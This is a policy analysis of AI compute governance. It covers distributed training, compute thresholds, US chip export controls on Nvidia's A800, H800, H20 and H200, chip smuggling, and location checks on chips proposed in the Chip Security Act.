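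Inference-time compute also has some advantages for hardware controls. If a model needs a lot of computing to do something dangerous, its user needs many chips for as long as the activity continues. Operating licences could limit that use, whereas a cap on training FLOP could not. But separate copies of a model barely need to communicate, so a user could run them in many small data centres.

### Training across distant sites

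Training usually needs much closer coordination between chips than inference does. In the standard method, each group of chips processes different data, and all the groups combine their corrections to the model after each step. If the links are slow, chips sit idle. This is why developers put chips close together and the 2023 order defined a cluster by its location and network speed.

Developers have found two ways to spread training across sites. The first, used by large companies, is to connect their own data centres with fast private fibre. Google trained the largest of its original Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. In 2025 Microsoft connected sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work on a single job. Frontier training therefore no longer has to happen in one building, although each building is still enormous.

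The other method needs far less communication, so it works over the ordinary internet. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites average their changes. If each site in the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 run sent one byte per parameter at every 38-minute synchronisation, its traffic would have averaged 35 megabits per second. The cluster definition in the 2023 order began at 100 gigabits per second, nearly 3,000 times as much.

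Such runs have grown but are still well behind the frontier. Developers trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens and released it in early 2026. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is roughly eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 used in late 2024 but about 0.5% of 10^26 FLOP.

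Efficiency gains could close most of this 200-fold gap. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, less than six times what Covenant-72B used. Someone training over the internet could then reach today's frontier with a fairly modest increase in scale. They would probably be less efficient than a company with a proper cluster, because averaging the copies of the model only occasionally can slow learning, and the best methods may not work as well over the internet.

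Reinforcement learning makes it easier to spread training across separate sites. It uses most of its compute to generate attempts at tasks, which each site can do with its own copy of the model. The sites send back the attempts and scores, and need new weights only from time to time. INTELLECT-2 used this approach in 2025 to train a 32-billion-parameter model on computers around the world. The shift towards reinforcement learning has therefore weakened both the assumption that capability depends on total compute and the assumption that training needs fast links.

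Limits on network speed are weakened the most. A trillion-parameter model that synchronised every 38 minutes, again at one byte per parameter, would need to send an average of only about 440 megabytes per second from each site, which is below the proposed limit of one gigabyte per second on traffic between groups of chips. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works well for a model that large, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a bandwidth limit will prevent it. A stricter limit would restrict more training but also interfere with ordinary uses of the chips.

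Cluster detection works better against companies than against people who want to hide. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Total AI compute has grown more slowly, at 2.6-fold a year, so the largest sites hold a growing share of it. Companies that have the technology to spread their computing across many sites are still building the biggest data centres they can, which are easy to find by satellite.

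Distributed training could make a hidden project harder to find by splitting it across small sites. At the roughly 1.4 kilowatts per GPU of a modern cabinet, 40,000 GPUs need about 56 megawatts, while a site with 1,000 needs only 1.4 megawatts and looks like many ordinary data centres. Efficiency gains have a similar effect even without distributed training, because the whole project could eventually fit on one small site.

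Cloud records could reveal some of these projects. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, at least when customers aren't trying to disguise it. Accuracy falls when a customer splits the training between several cloud companies, because each company has records only of its own share. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to verify customers' identities and track each customer's chip-hours. The companies would also have to share that information to catch a customer who splits the work. They would still have no records from privately owned chips.

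Spreading training across distant sites is less of a problem for on-chip meters, because a chip can count its operations wherever it is. In the FlexHEG design, the list of counts travels with the data, so the design could add up the work done at several sites. Every chip involved would still need a meter, and the total would be an imperfect guide to capability.

backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One proposal, called Plan A, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier training takes less compute than its designers thought, smaller clusters matter and a pause could not safely last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities need. In Nesov's illustration, a model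 that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP would still take 10^26 after a threefold improvement in methods. The reply is fair for existing clusters, but at sixfold a year such a reduction takes only about seven months.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds usually accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use thresholds only to decide which models to examine further. Developers would notify the government of any model above the threshold and test it, and the results would determine whether it needed any safeguards. On this view, a harmless model above the threshold would mean some extra paperwork for its developer, and regulators can update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changes.

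Compute has advantages as a first filter. Epoch AI points out that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figure is comparable across companies. A capability test can't be run until the model exists, and by then someone could have stolen it or the company could be using it internally. Epoch AI also expected the strongest capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute.

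Anthropic's disclosure weakens that last expectation. A filter still works if many harmless models are above the threshold, but it fails if powerful ones are below it, because nobody then examines them closely. Revising the threshold regularly would help, although the compute needed could fall sixfold between yearly reviews. Legislators could instead write a yearly reduction into the law, or let an agency add individual models based on test results, as the European Commission already can.

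Kaplan would have developers keep pretraining loss as an early warning, then test finished models for general capability and the ability to evade monitoring. Developers would also track how much AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access to unreleased models similar to what employees have. Combining these measures would be better than relying on any single number, but it works only at companies that give evaluators access.

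Regulators could also apply the rules to companies instead of individual training runs, which Epoch AI suggests as a way to avoid arguments about which FLOP to count. This fits Kaplan's point that frontier companies need enormous amounts of compute for research even when their final training runs are small. A developer could keep every run below 10^26 FLOP but would find it much harder to lead the industry without a large and visible supply of chips.

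None of this helps much with a treaty that bans training above some amount of compute. The governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring smaller clusters under the ban. If the limit had to fall sixfold a year, one that starts at the equivalent of 40,000 H100s running for three months would have to drop to about 1,100 after two years and about 30 after four, few enough to fit in four ordinary servers.

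## Have export controls tied to chip specifications kept up?

US export rules also depend on published thresholds, but these apply to chips rather than training runs. Anyone who wants to send a chip above the limits to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the rules. Since October 2022, BIS has repeatedly changed the limits or its policy on granting licences. Twice, Nvidia was selling a new chip that complied with the limits within about five months, and BIS took much longer to respond.

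### How the rules define a controlled chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same in that format. Multiplying by bit length therefore stops a company from lowering a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different format.

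The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4. Without a density limit, a company could sell many small chips that each fell below the TPP limit, and the buyer could join them together.

Under the rules BIS issued in October 2023, the strictest controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covers slower chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

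Nvidia's H20, which it made for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the second tier's limit of 2,400. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below the other limit of 3.2. The H20 uses the same silicon as the H100 with much of its computing ability disabled, but the disabled parts still count towards its area, which lowers its density.

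| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 141 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Speed of links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Neither formula includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but about 20% more memory bandwidth.

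### The first rule and the A800

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it was fast at both processing and communicating with other chips. The limits were 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and 600 gigabytes per second for links between chips. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip at the time, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

In November 2022, one month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, a version of the A100 with the link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second and the processing speed unchanged. The government had already warned Nvidia in August that it would need licences for the A100. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, followed in March 2023.

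The Chinese company DeepSeek later showed that the slower links were a real but manageable limitation. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. To cope with the slower links, its engineers reserved up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or about 15%, for moving data.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and controlling chips by TPP and performance density. The new rule came 11 months after the A800 and seven months after the H800. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, more than a year after the H800 became illegal to sell to China without a licence. An export rule stops new sales, but customers keep the chips they already own.

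### The H20 and the assumption that failed

Details of the H20 appeared in the press within weeks of the October 2023 rule, and Nvidia was taking orders by early 2024. The rule was based on the assumption that a chip with a low processing speed would have limited use for advanced AI. That is roughly true of training, where a chip processes many words at once and spends most of its time on arithmetic. It would take almost seven H20s to match one H100's processing speed.

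Inference is different because a model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory, but it may do very little arithmetic with them. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that much about 57 times a second, so when serving a single user it can generate at most 57 tokens a second. An H100 can generate at most 48. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the H20 would use less than 3% of its peak 8-bit speed.

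A company can serve many users at once, so that each time a chip reads the model's weights, it produces a token for every user. The amount of arithmetic per reading then grows with the number of users. In this example, the H20 reaches its processing limit at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295, so at full load the H100 could produce almost seven times as much text as the H20. The TPP limit therefore did restrict a busy chatbot service with short conversations.

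Reasoning models reduced the H100's advantage over the H20. They generate thousands of tokens before they answer, and for every new token the chip must reread a stored record of that user's text. Users cannot share these records, so memory traffic grows with the number of users as well as the length of the text. The H20's larger memory can also hold more of these records. Reinforcement learning made chips like the H20 more useful for training too, because most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into inference.

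OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, but it exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 remained legal to export. The government did not tell Nvidia until April 2025 that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or link bandwidth. This was 18 months after the October 2023 rule and seven months after o1. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter alone before the requirement stopped sales.

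Engineers already knew in 2023 that memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text, but the share of the industry's compute used to generate long answers later grew. A rule that included memory bandwidth from the start would have avoided most of the problem, though it would also have covered more chips with ordinary uses.

### The reversals of 2025

The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government would grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and sales barely resumed.

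BIS also abandoned its most ambitious rule that year. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, with unrestricted access for close allies and limits on most other countries. Many countries would have had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS announced in May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would not enforce the rule.

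It took another 18 months to remove most of the rule from the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied, because the rule had also written some older BIS guidance into law.

### H200 sales resume, then stop

In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS implemented this in a January 2026 rule that moved license applications for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

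The new rule corrected the H20 mistake. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), an applicant must report memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link speed and peak power as well as TPP, and must explain any change to a chip's specifications. An independent American laboratory must confirm the figures. The total TPP that a company exports to China and Macau must also stay below 50% of what it ships to customers in the United States.

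The change was larger for training than for inference. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, which matches the difference in TPP. But the H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth. The paper also reports an estimate that China could buy almost a million H200s under the policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

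Actual sales were far smaller. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in late August, seven months after the rule. In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At about $27,000 per chip, that would be roughly 90,000 chips. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, without saying why or whether the halt was permanent.

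US licences were no longer the main obstacle. The United States had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, but Beijing was limiting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. Together, those chips could complete 15 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in a little over three months. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, enough for one such run in just over a year.

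### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in another country. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy advanced Nvidia chips and legally rent them to a customer in Beijing.

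BIS asked for comments on the problem in October 2023, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to cloud services in January 2026. BIS issued its own rule in November 2026, just over four years after the first chip controls. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule but said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

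BIS (2026) attributes the change to rapid advances in cloud computing and AI infrastructure. These advances explain only part of the delay. Tang and Tran agree that renting has become a better substitute for owning chips, but note that AI companies have rented large clusters for years.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to about 760 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries of those companies count too, wherever they operate. The limit applies to the combined total of sites that are linked to work as one, and the rule also applies if an owner starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally need a licence too, because BIS thinks buyers there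 might divert them to China.

A limit of 760 H100s is strict by the standards of frontier training, since they would need about 14 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. But in about five months they could supply as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for V3. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, then a year from now 760 chips will be able to do what takes about 4,500 today.

Customers could also split their work between unconnected data centres. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran convened pointed out that if a customer can divide a job between ten clusters, the limit may need to be ten times lower. A limit that low, about 76 H100s, would affect universities and startups, and cloud companies would have to share much more information about their customers.

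The rule's big advantage over a ban on sales is that a cloud company can end a rental. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or BIS may restrict their future chip supplies. BIS therefore has some control over older chips abroad, whereas it could do nothing about the H800s already in China. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rental arrangements are open to challenge, so enforcement could take longer than 90 days.

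### The position in December 2026

BIS still refuses licences by default for Blackwell and other chips above the H200's level. It reviews H200 applications case by case, but Nvidia isn't shipping any H200s to China. The remote-access rule is in force, and BIS will accept comments on it until 19 January 2027.

Congress is moving to make parts of the policy harder to reverse. In July 2026 lawmakers attached three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures on 3 December. This was the last approval the measures needed from congressional leaders, but Congress had not passed the bill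 as of early December.

The most important measure, described by Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses most such sales, so the ban would mainly stop the administration from changing its mind. Nvidia, which used to oppose tighter controls, now says that Congress and the administration should decide which chips can go to countries of concern and how many. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that the company is also applying the remote-access rule worldwide and supports making it law.

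### Did the controls work?

Whether the export controls have kept up depends on what they were for. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, instead of staying a couple of generations ahead as it had before. The H200 policy is closer to the older approach. Tang and Tran argue that the government has never decided whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or influence how it develops.

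There is good evidence that the controls reduced the compute available to Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, which suggests that they could not get enough at home. If a million H200s would have been more than double China's expected output of comparable chips, refusing to sell them withheld a great deal of computing power. Even Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which predicts that the controls will largely fail, says that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

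The share of the gap due to the controls is harder to estimate. Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones anyway, because they had less money to invest. Since 2025 Beijing has also held back imports that the United States would allow. Attributing the whole gap to US policy would mean counting the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong as a success for American controls, even though China kept them out.

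Chatham House mainly objects that better algorithms and model designs have made the focus on hardware out of date. It points to DeepSeek, which released a strong model much more cheaply than its American competitors. But DeepSeek's V3 model is at least as good an example of a badly drawn rule, since it was trained on H800 chips, which had the H100's full processing speed. If the October 2022 rule had used the October 2023 limits, DeepSeek would have needed another source of chips.

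Efficiency gains also do less damage to a policy of staying ahead than to a ban on one capability, because American companies can use better methods too and have more chips to run them on. As chips improve, a fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best ones. The H100's TPP was 3.3 times the limit of 4,800, and the Blackwell B200's is about 7.5 times. The same limit can therefore become more effective at preserving a lead even as it becomes less effective at preventing a dangerous use.

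Other critics consider the controls self-defeating because they give China a reason to build its own industry. Beijing has reportedly made some companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing foreign ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Tang and Tran warn that each new condition on American chips may shorten the time China depends on them. However, they saw no sign that allowing H200 sales was changing China's push for self-reliance. That weakens the case for selling more chips to keep China dependent, although Tang and Tran were writing in February 2026, about six months before the first H200 shipments.

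Chinese companies have got around the controls with smuggled chips as well as rented ones. The controls have probably made advanced compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but they have not prevented Chinese companies from building strong models. The controls would have been more effective if BIS had covered the H800, the H20's memory and remote access sooner.

### Faster than a chip, slower than a product line

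A new chip takes two to four years to develop, while BIS can change a rule almost at once. Its January 2026 rule took effect two days after release, and in April 2025 it restricted the H20 with only a letter. Deciding what a rule should be takes longer, because officials have to notice a new product, work out what it can do, agree with other departments, and deal with objections from companies and allies.

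Nvidia can respond to export controls without designing a new chip. It made the A800, H800 and H20 by slowing down or disabling parts of existing designs, so it skipped most of the design cycle. BIS also publishes exact limits, so Nvidia knows how far to reduce a chip's performance.

| US rule | Redesigned chip | Time from rule to chip | Time from chip to next restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800, announced November 2022 | 1 month | 11 months |
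| October 2022 | H800, announced March 2023 | 5 months | 7 months |
| October 2023 | H20, on order by early 2024 | About 4 months | About 14 months |

Each of these chips therefore stayed legal to sell for longer than Nvidia took to adapt it, and much longer for the A800 and H20. Faster rule-making would help, but BIS would have to act within weeks to keep up with a company that is only disabling features.

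BIS could instead make redesigning chips less useful. The April 2025 letter did this by covering any chip with bandwidth like the H20's, and the January 2026 rule did it by requiring companies to explain changed specifications. A cap on total compute sold also works better than a limit on each chip, because a buyer cannot get around it by ordering more of a slower model. But broader rules like these give officials more discretion, which makes it harder for companies to know in advance what they may sell.

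Discretion also makes a policy easier to reverse, as happened with the H20 in 2025. At a House hearing in January 2026, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress to overturn the H200 policy and set lasting limits. Legislation would give chip companies and allies more certainty, but Congress is slower than BIS to correct a mistake. If the 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips took effect at the start of 2027, it would run until mid-2028, the year in which Nvidia plans to release Feynman. By then Blackwell would be at least two generations old, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to renew the ban for chips that American companies were starting to replace.

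## How quickly can location checks be added to chips already sold?

A location check gives evidence of roughly where a chip is. It can run as software on many AI chips that companies already own, so adding one doesn't require waiting years for new chips. Researchers, members of Congress and Nvidia have argued about location checks in public since 2024. Most estimates of how long engineers need are six months to a year. Congress had still not passed a law requiring the checks by early December 2026, almost 19 months after members proposed it.

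### The scale of smuggling

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate that Tavenner (2026) cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If each chip was as fast as an H100, together they would have made up about 2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and could have completed 11 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months.

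The true number could be much higher or lower. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, and the amount smuggled in those schemes is a minimum. Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the rest, but nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. If half goes undetected, the total is twice the known amount, and if 90% does, the total is ten times the known amount.

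Smuggling is easy partly because most of these chips never pass through the United States. Factories in Asia make them, and a chip may then go through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and $4.6 billion worth of chips brought in by one importer.

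In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

To catch smugglers, BIS relies mainly on trade records, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers help only with shipments that officials already suspect, but a location check could cover every chip a company exports.

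### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur. A trusted server nearby, called a landmark, sends one of the chips a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key, as in remote attestation, and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and uses the elapsed time to calculate the farthest away that chip could be.

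Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The nearest point on the Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so this reply would show that the chip was not in Hainan or mainland China. A 30-millisecond round trip would allow a distance of up to 3,000 km, which would not rule out either location.

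The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment slows the signal down. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum, even if the delay comes from a busy network or from the time the chip takes to sign its reply. Slow replies therefore make the check less informative, but they don't make a distant chip look near. Landmarks in several places can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

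*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes the case for this method and puts its precision at about 10 km to 1,000 km. GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but its signals may not reach inside a data centre and are cheap to fake. Methods based on nearby phone masts or wifi networks are also fairly precise, but rely on insecure infrastructure and typically need an added antenna.

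IAPS recommended adding a check that shows a chip is outside a restricted country as soon as possible. Finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world is much harder, and IAPS thought it needed more research. IAPS estimated that a software version of the simpler check would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

That estimate may be too low. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate, in which good coverage would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. But even $12.5 million would buy only about 460 H200s. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so regulators may not need to build many of their own.

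IAPS acknowledges that an opponent with advanced technology could manipulate the location check, though it expects most smugglers not to try. The check also depends on keeping each chip's identifying key secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead, and they correctly recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests. That could make pings more secure, but small tests are weak evidence of how well the method would work on millions of chips.

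Regulators would also need a register of which chips should reply. A smuggled chip that doesn't reply won't reveal its location, but if the register shows who bought it, officials will know which sale to investigate.

### Pings compared with inspections

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five categories of location check:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
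- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, methods based on nearby networks, and pings

Of the methods considered, only physical inspections and pings were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. For example, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) warns that a company could use AI to fake the video in a remote inspection.

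The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This makes sense because an inspector has to visit every site, while a server can check thousands of chips remotely. But pings have little track record against determined smugglers, so any simulation has to assume how often smugglers would defeat them. Feldgoise says that nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

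Inspections would still be useful after a ping raises suspicion, because someone has to find out what happened to a missing chip. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections. Avellar similarly suggests using pings first, then video or site visits when something looks wrong. This approach would suit BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar doubts that even this would be enough.

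### How much of the delay was engineering?

| Date | Event | Months since Congress received the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | IAPS proposes a software-only location check | |
| May 2025 | Members of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act | 0 |
| December 2025 | Nvidia announces Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that can show where chips are | 7 |
| March 2026 | A House committee passes a revised bill | 10 |
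| November 2026 | Nvidia says it will require the tool at some foreign cloud companies | 18 |

The engineering work would take between a third and two thirds of those 18 months, according to published estimates. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that switching on location checks across Nvidia's chips could take as little as six months, and Avellar lists pings among the methods possible within about a year. Critics of the bill pointed out that major changes to chip designs take two to three years. But James Petrie, who proposed the firmware licences, replied that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already in its processors.

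Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence seven months after the bill's introduction. It may have started work earlier, so this doesn't measure the development time, but it fits the shorter estimates. Almost another year passed before Nvidia said it would require any customers to use the tool. Some of that time may have gone into improving it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Nvidia was offering the tool as a free service with open-source code, and that it could also use cryptography to check whether a GPU was genuine and unaltered.

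Nvidia had commercial reasons to wait. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, and Nvidia said they had no kill switches or back doors. A ping needs neither, but Nvidia worried that foreign customers would stop trusting its products if they thought the US government could track the chips, and some might then have bought from Chinese competitors such as Huawei.

The political delay came from both Congress and industry. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan supported exploring location checks, but that month trade groups asked a House committee for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any legislation. The bill did not pass that committee until March 2026.

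By late November 2026 Nvidia was under much more pressure. US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling, and news reports had revealed Huang's relationship with one of its former executives. Nvidia announced its new requirement on 30 November, and the next day House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. The timing suggests that political pressure rather than a technical advance led Nvidia to act. In written evidence to the Senate (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), Huang said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

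### Is the technology really untested?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed computer chips and cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

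Foster wants the bill to pass and has neither written nor public confirmation from Nvidia, but other evidence supports his claim. Independent experts told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

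The association's claim that location checks are "untested" is stronger than its claim that they are "infeasible". A demonstration on a few H100s doesn't show how well a system would work with millions of chips, unreliable networks and owners who want to deceive it. The trade groups want companies to validate the technology at global scale before any mandate. The Action Fund points out that this condition would be impossible to meet, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. It would be better to start with exports to the countries where diversion is most common, and extend the checks as problems are fixed.

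### What the Chip Security Act would require

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill covered high-performance AI chips already under US export controls. Exporters would have had to add a security mechanism to these chips before sending them abroad, and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The mechanism could include regular contact with a server to confirm a chip's location. The deadline would have been 180 days after the bill became law.

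The House committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that the industry lobbied for the extra time, and urges Commerce to move faster than the deadline. The bill allows this because one year is the maximum.

The revised bill would let Commerce choose on-site inspections, statements from companies or location signals. Any one of these would be enough, so the bill doesn't require pings. The mechanism must also use techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, which answers much of the industry's objection. But this flexibility means Commerce could choose a weak method. Rehman notes that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could prepare the building before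 they arrived.

In mid-November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill. Since then Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has given the last approval needed for the defence bill's export-control measures, and Faisal reports that the bill's text could be released within days. The Chip Security Act will therefore probably become law soon, although its wording and deadlines could still change. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that using the defence bill has cut short debate on a new kind of export control. The objection is fair, since the measure could affect every advanced chip sold abroad, though Congress has had the Chip Security Act for a year and a half.

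If the committee's version becomes law in December 2026, the requirement must start by December 2027. If Congress had put the original text into the defence bill a year earlier, the deadline would have been in mid-2026. If the world's AI compute keeps growing at its current rate of 2.6-fold a year, it will roughly quadruple in the 18 months between those two deadlines.

### Which chips would the checks reach?

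The Chip Security Act would add location checks to far fewer of the chips already sold than the technology allows. The committee's text applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip already installed in a Malaysian data centre seems to fall outside the requirement until its owner re-exports or transfers it. If AI compute outside the United States keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the requirement starts in December 2027, chips sold after that date would make up about 62% of that compute by the end of 2028 and 85% by the end of 2029. Covering most of it would therefore take more than three and a half years from the bill's introduction, although the engineering needed only six months to a year.

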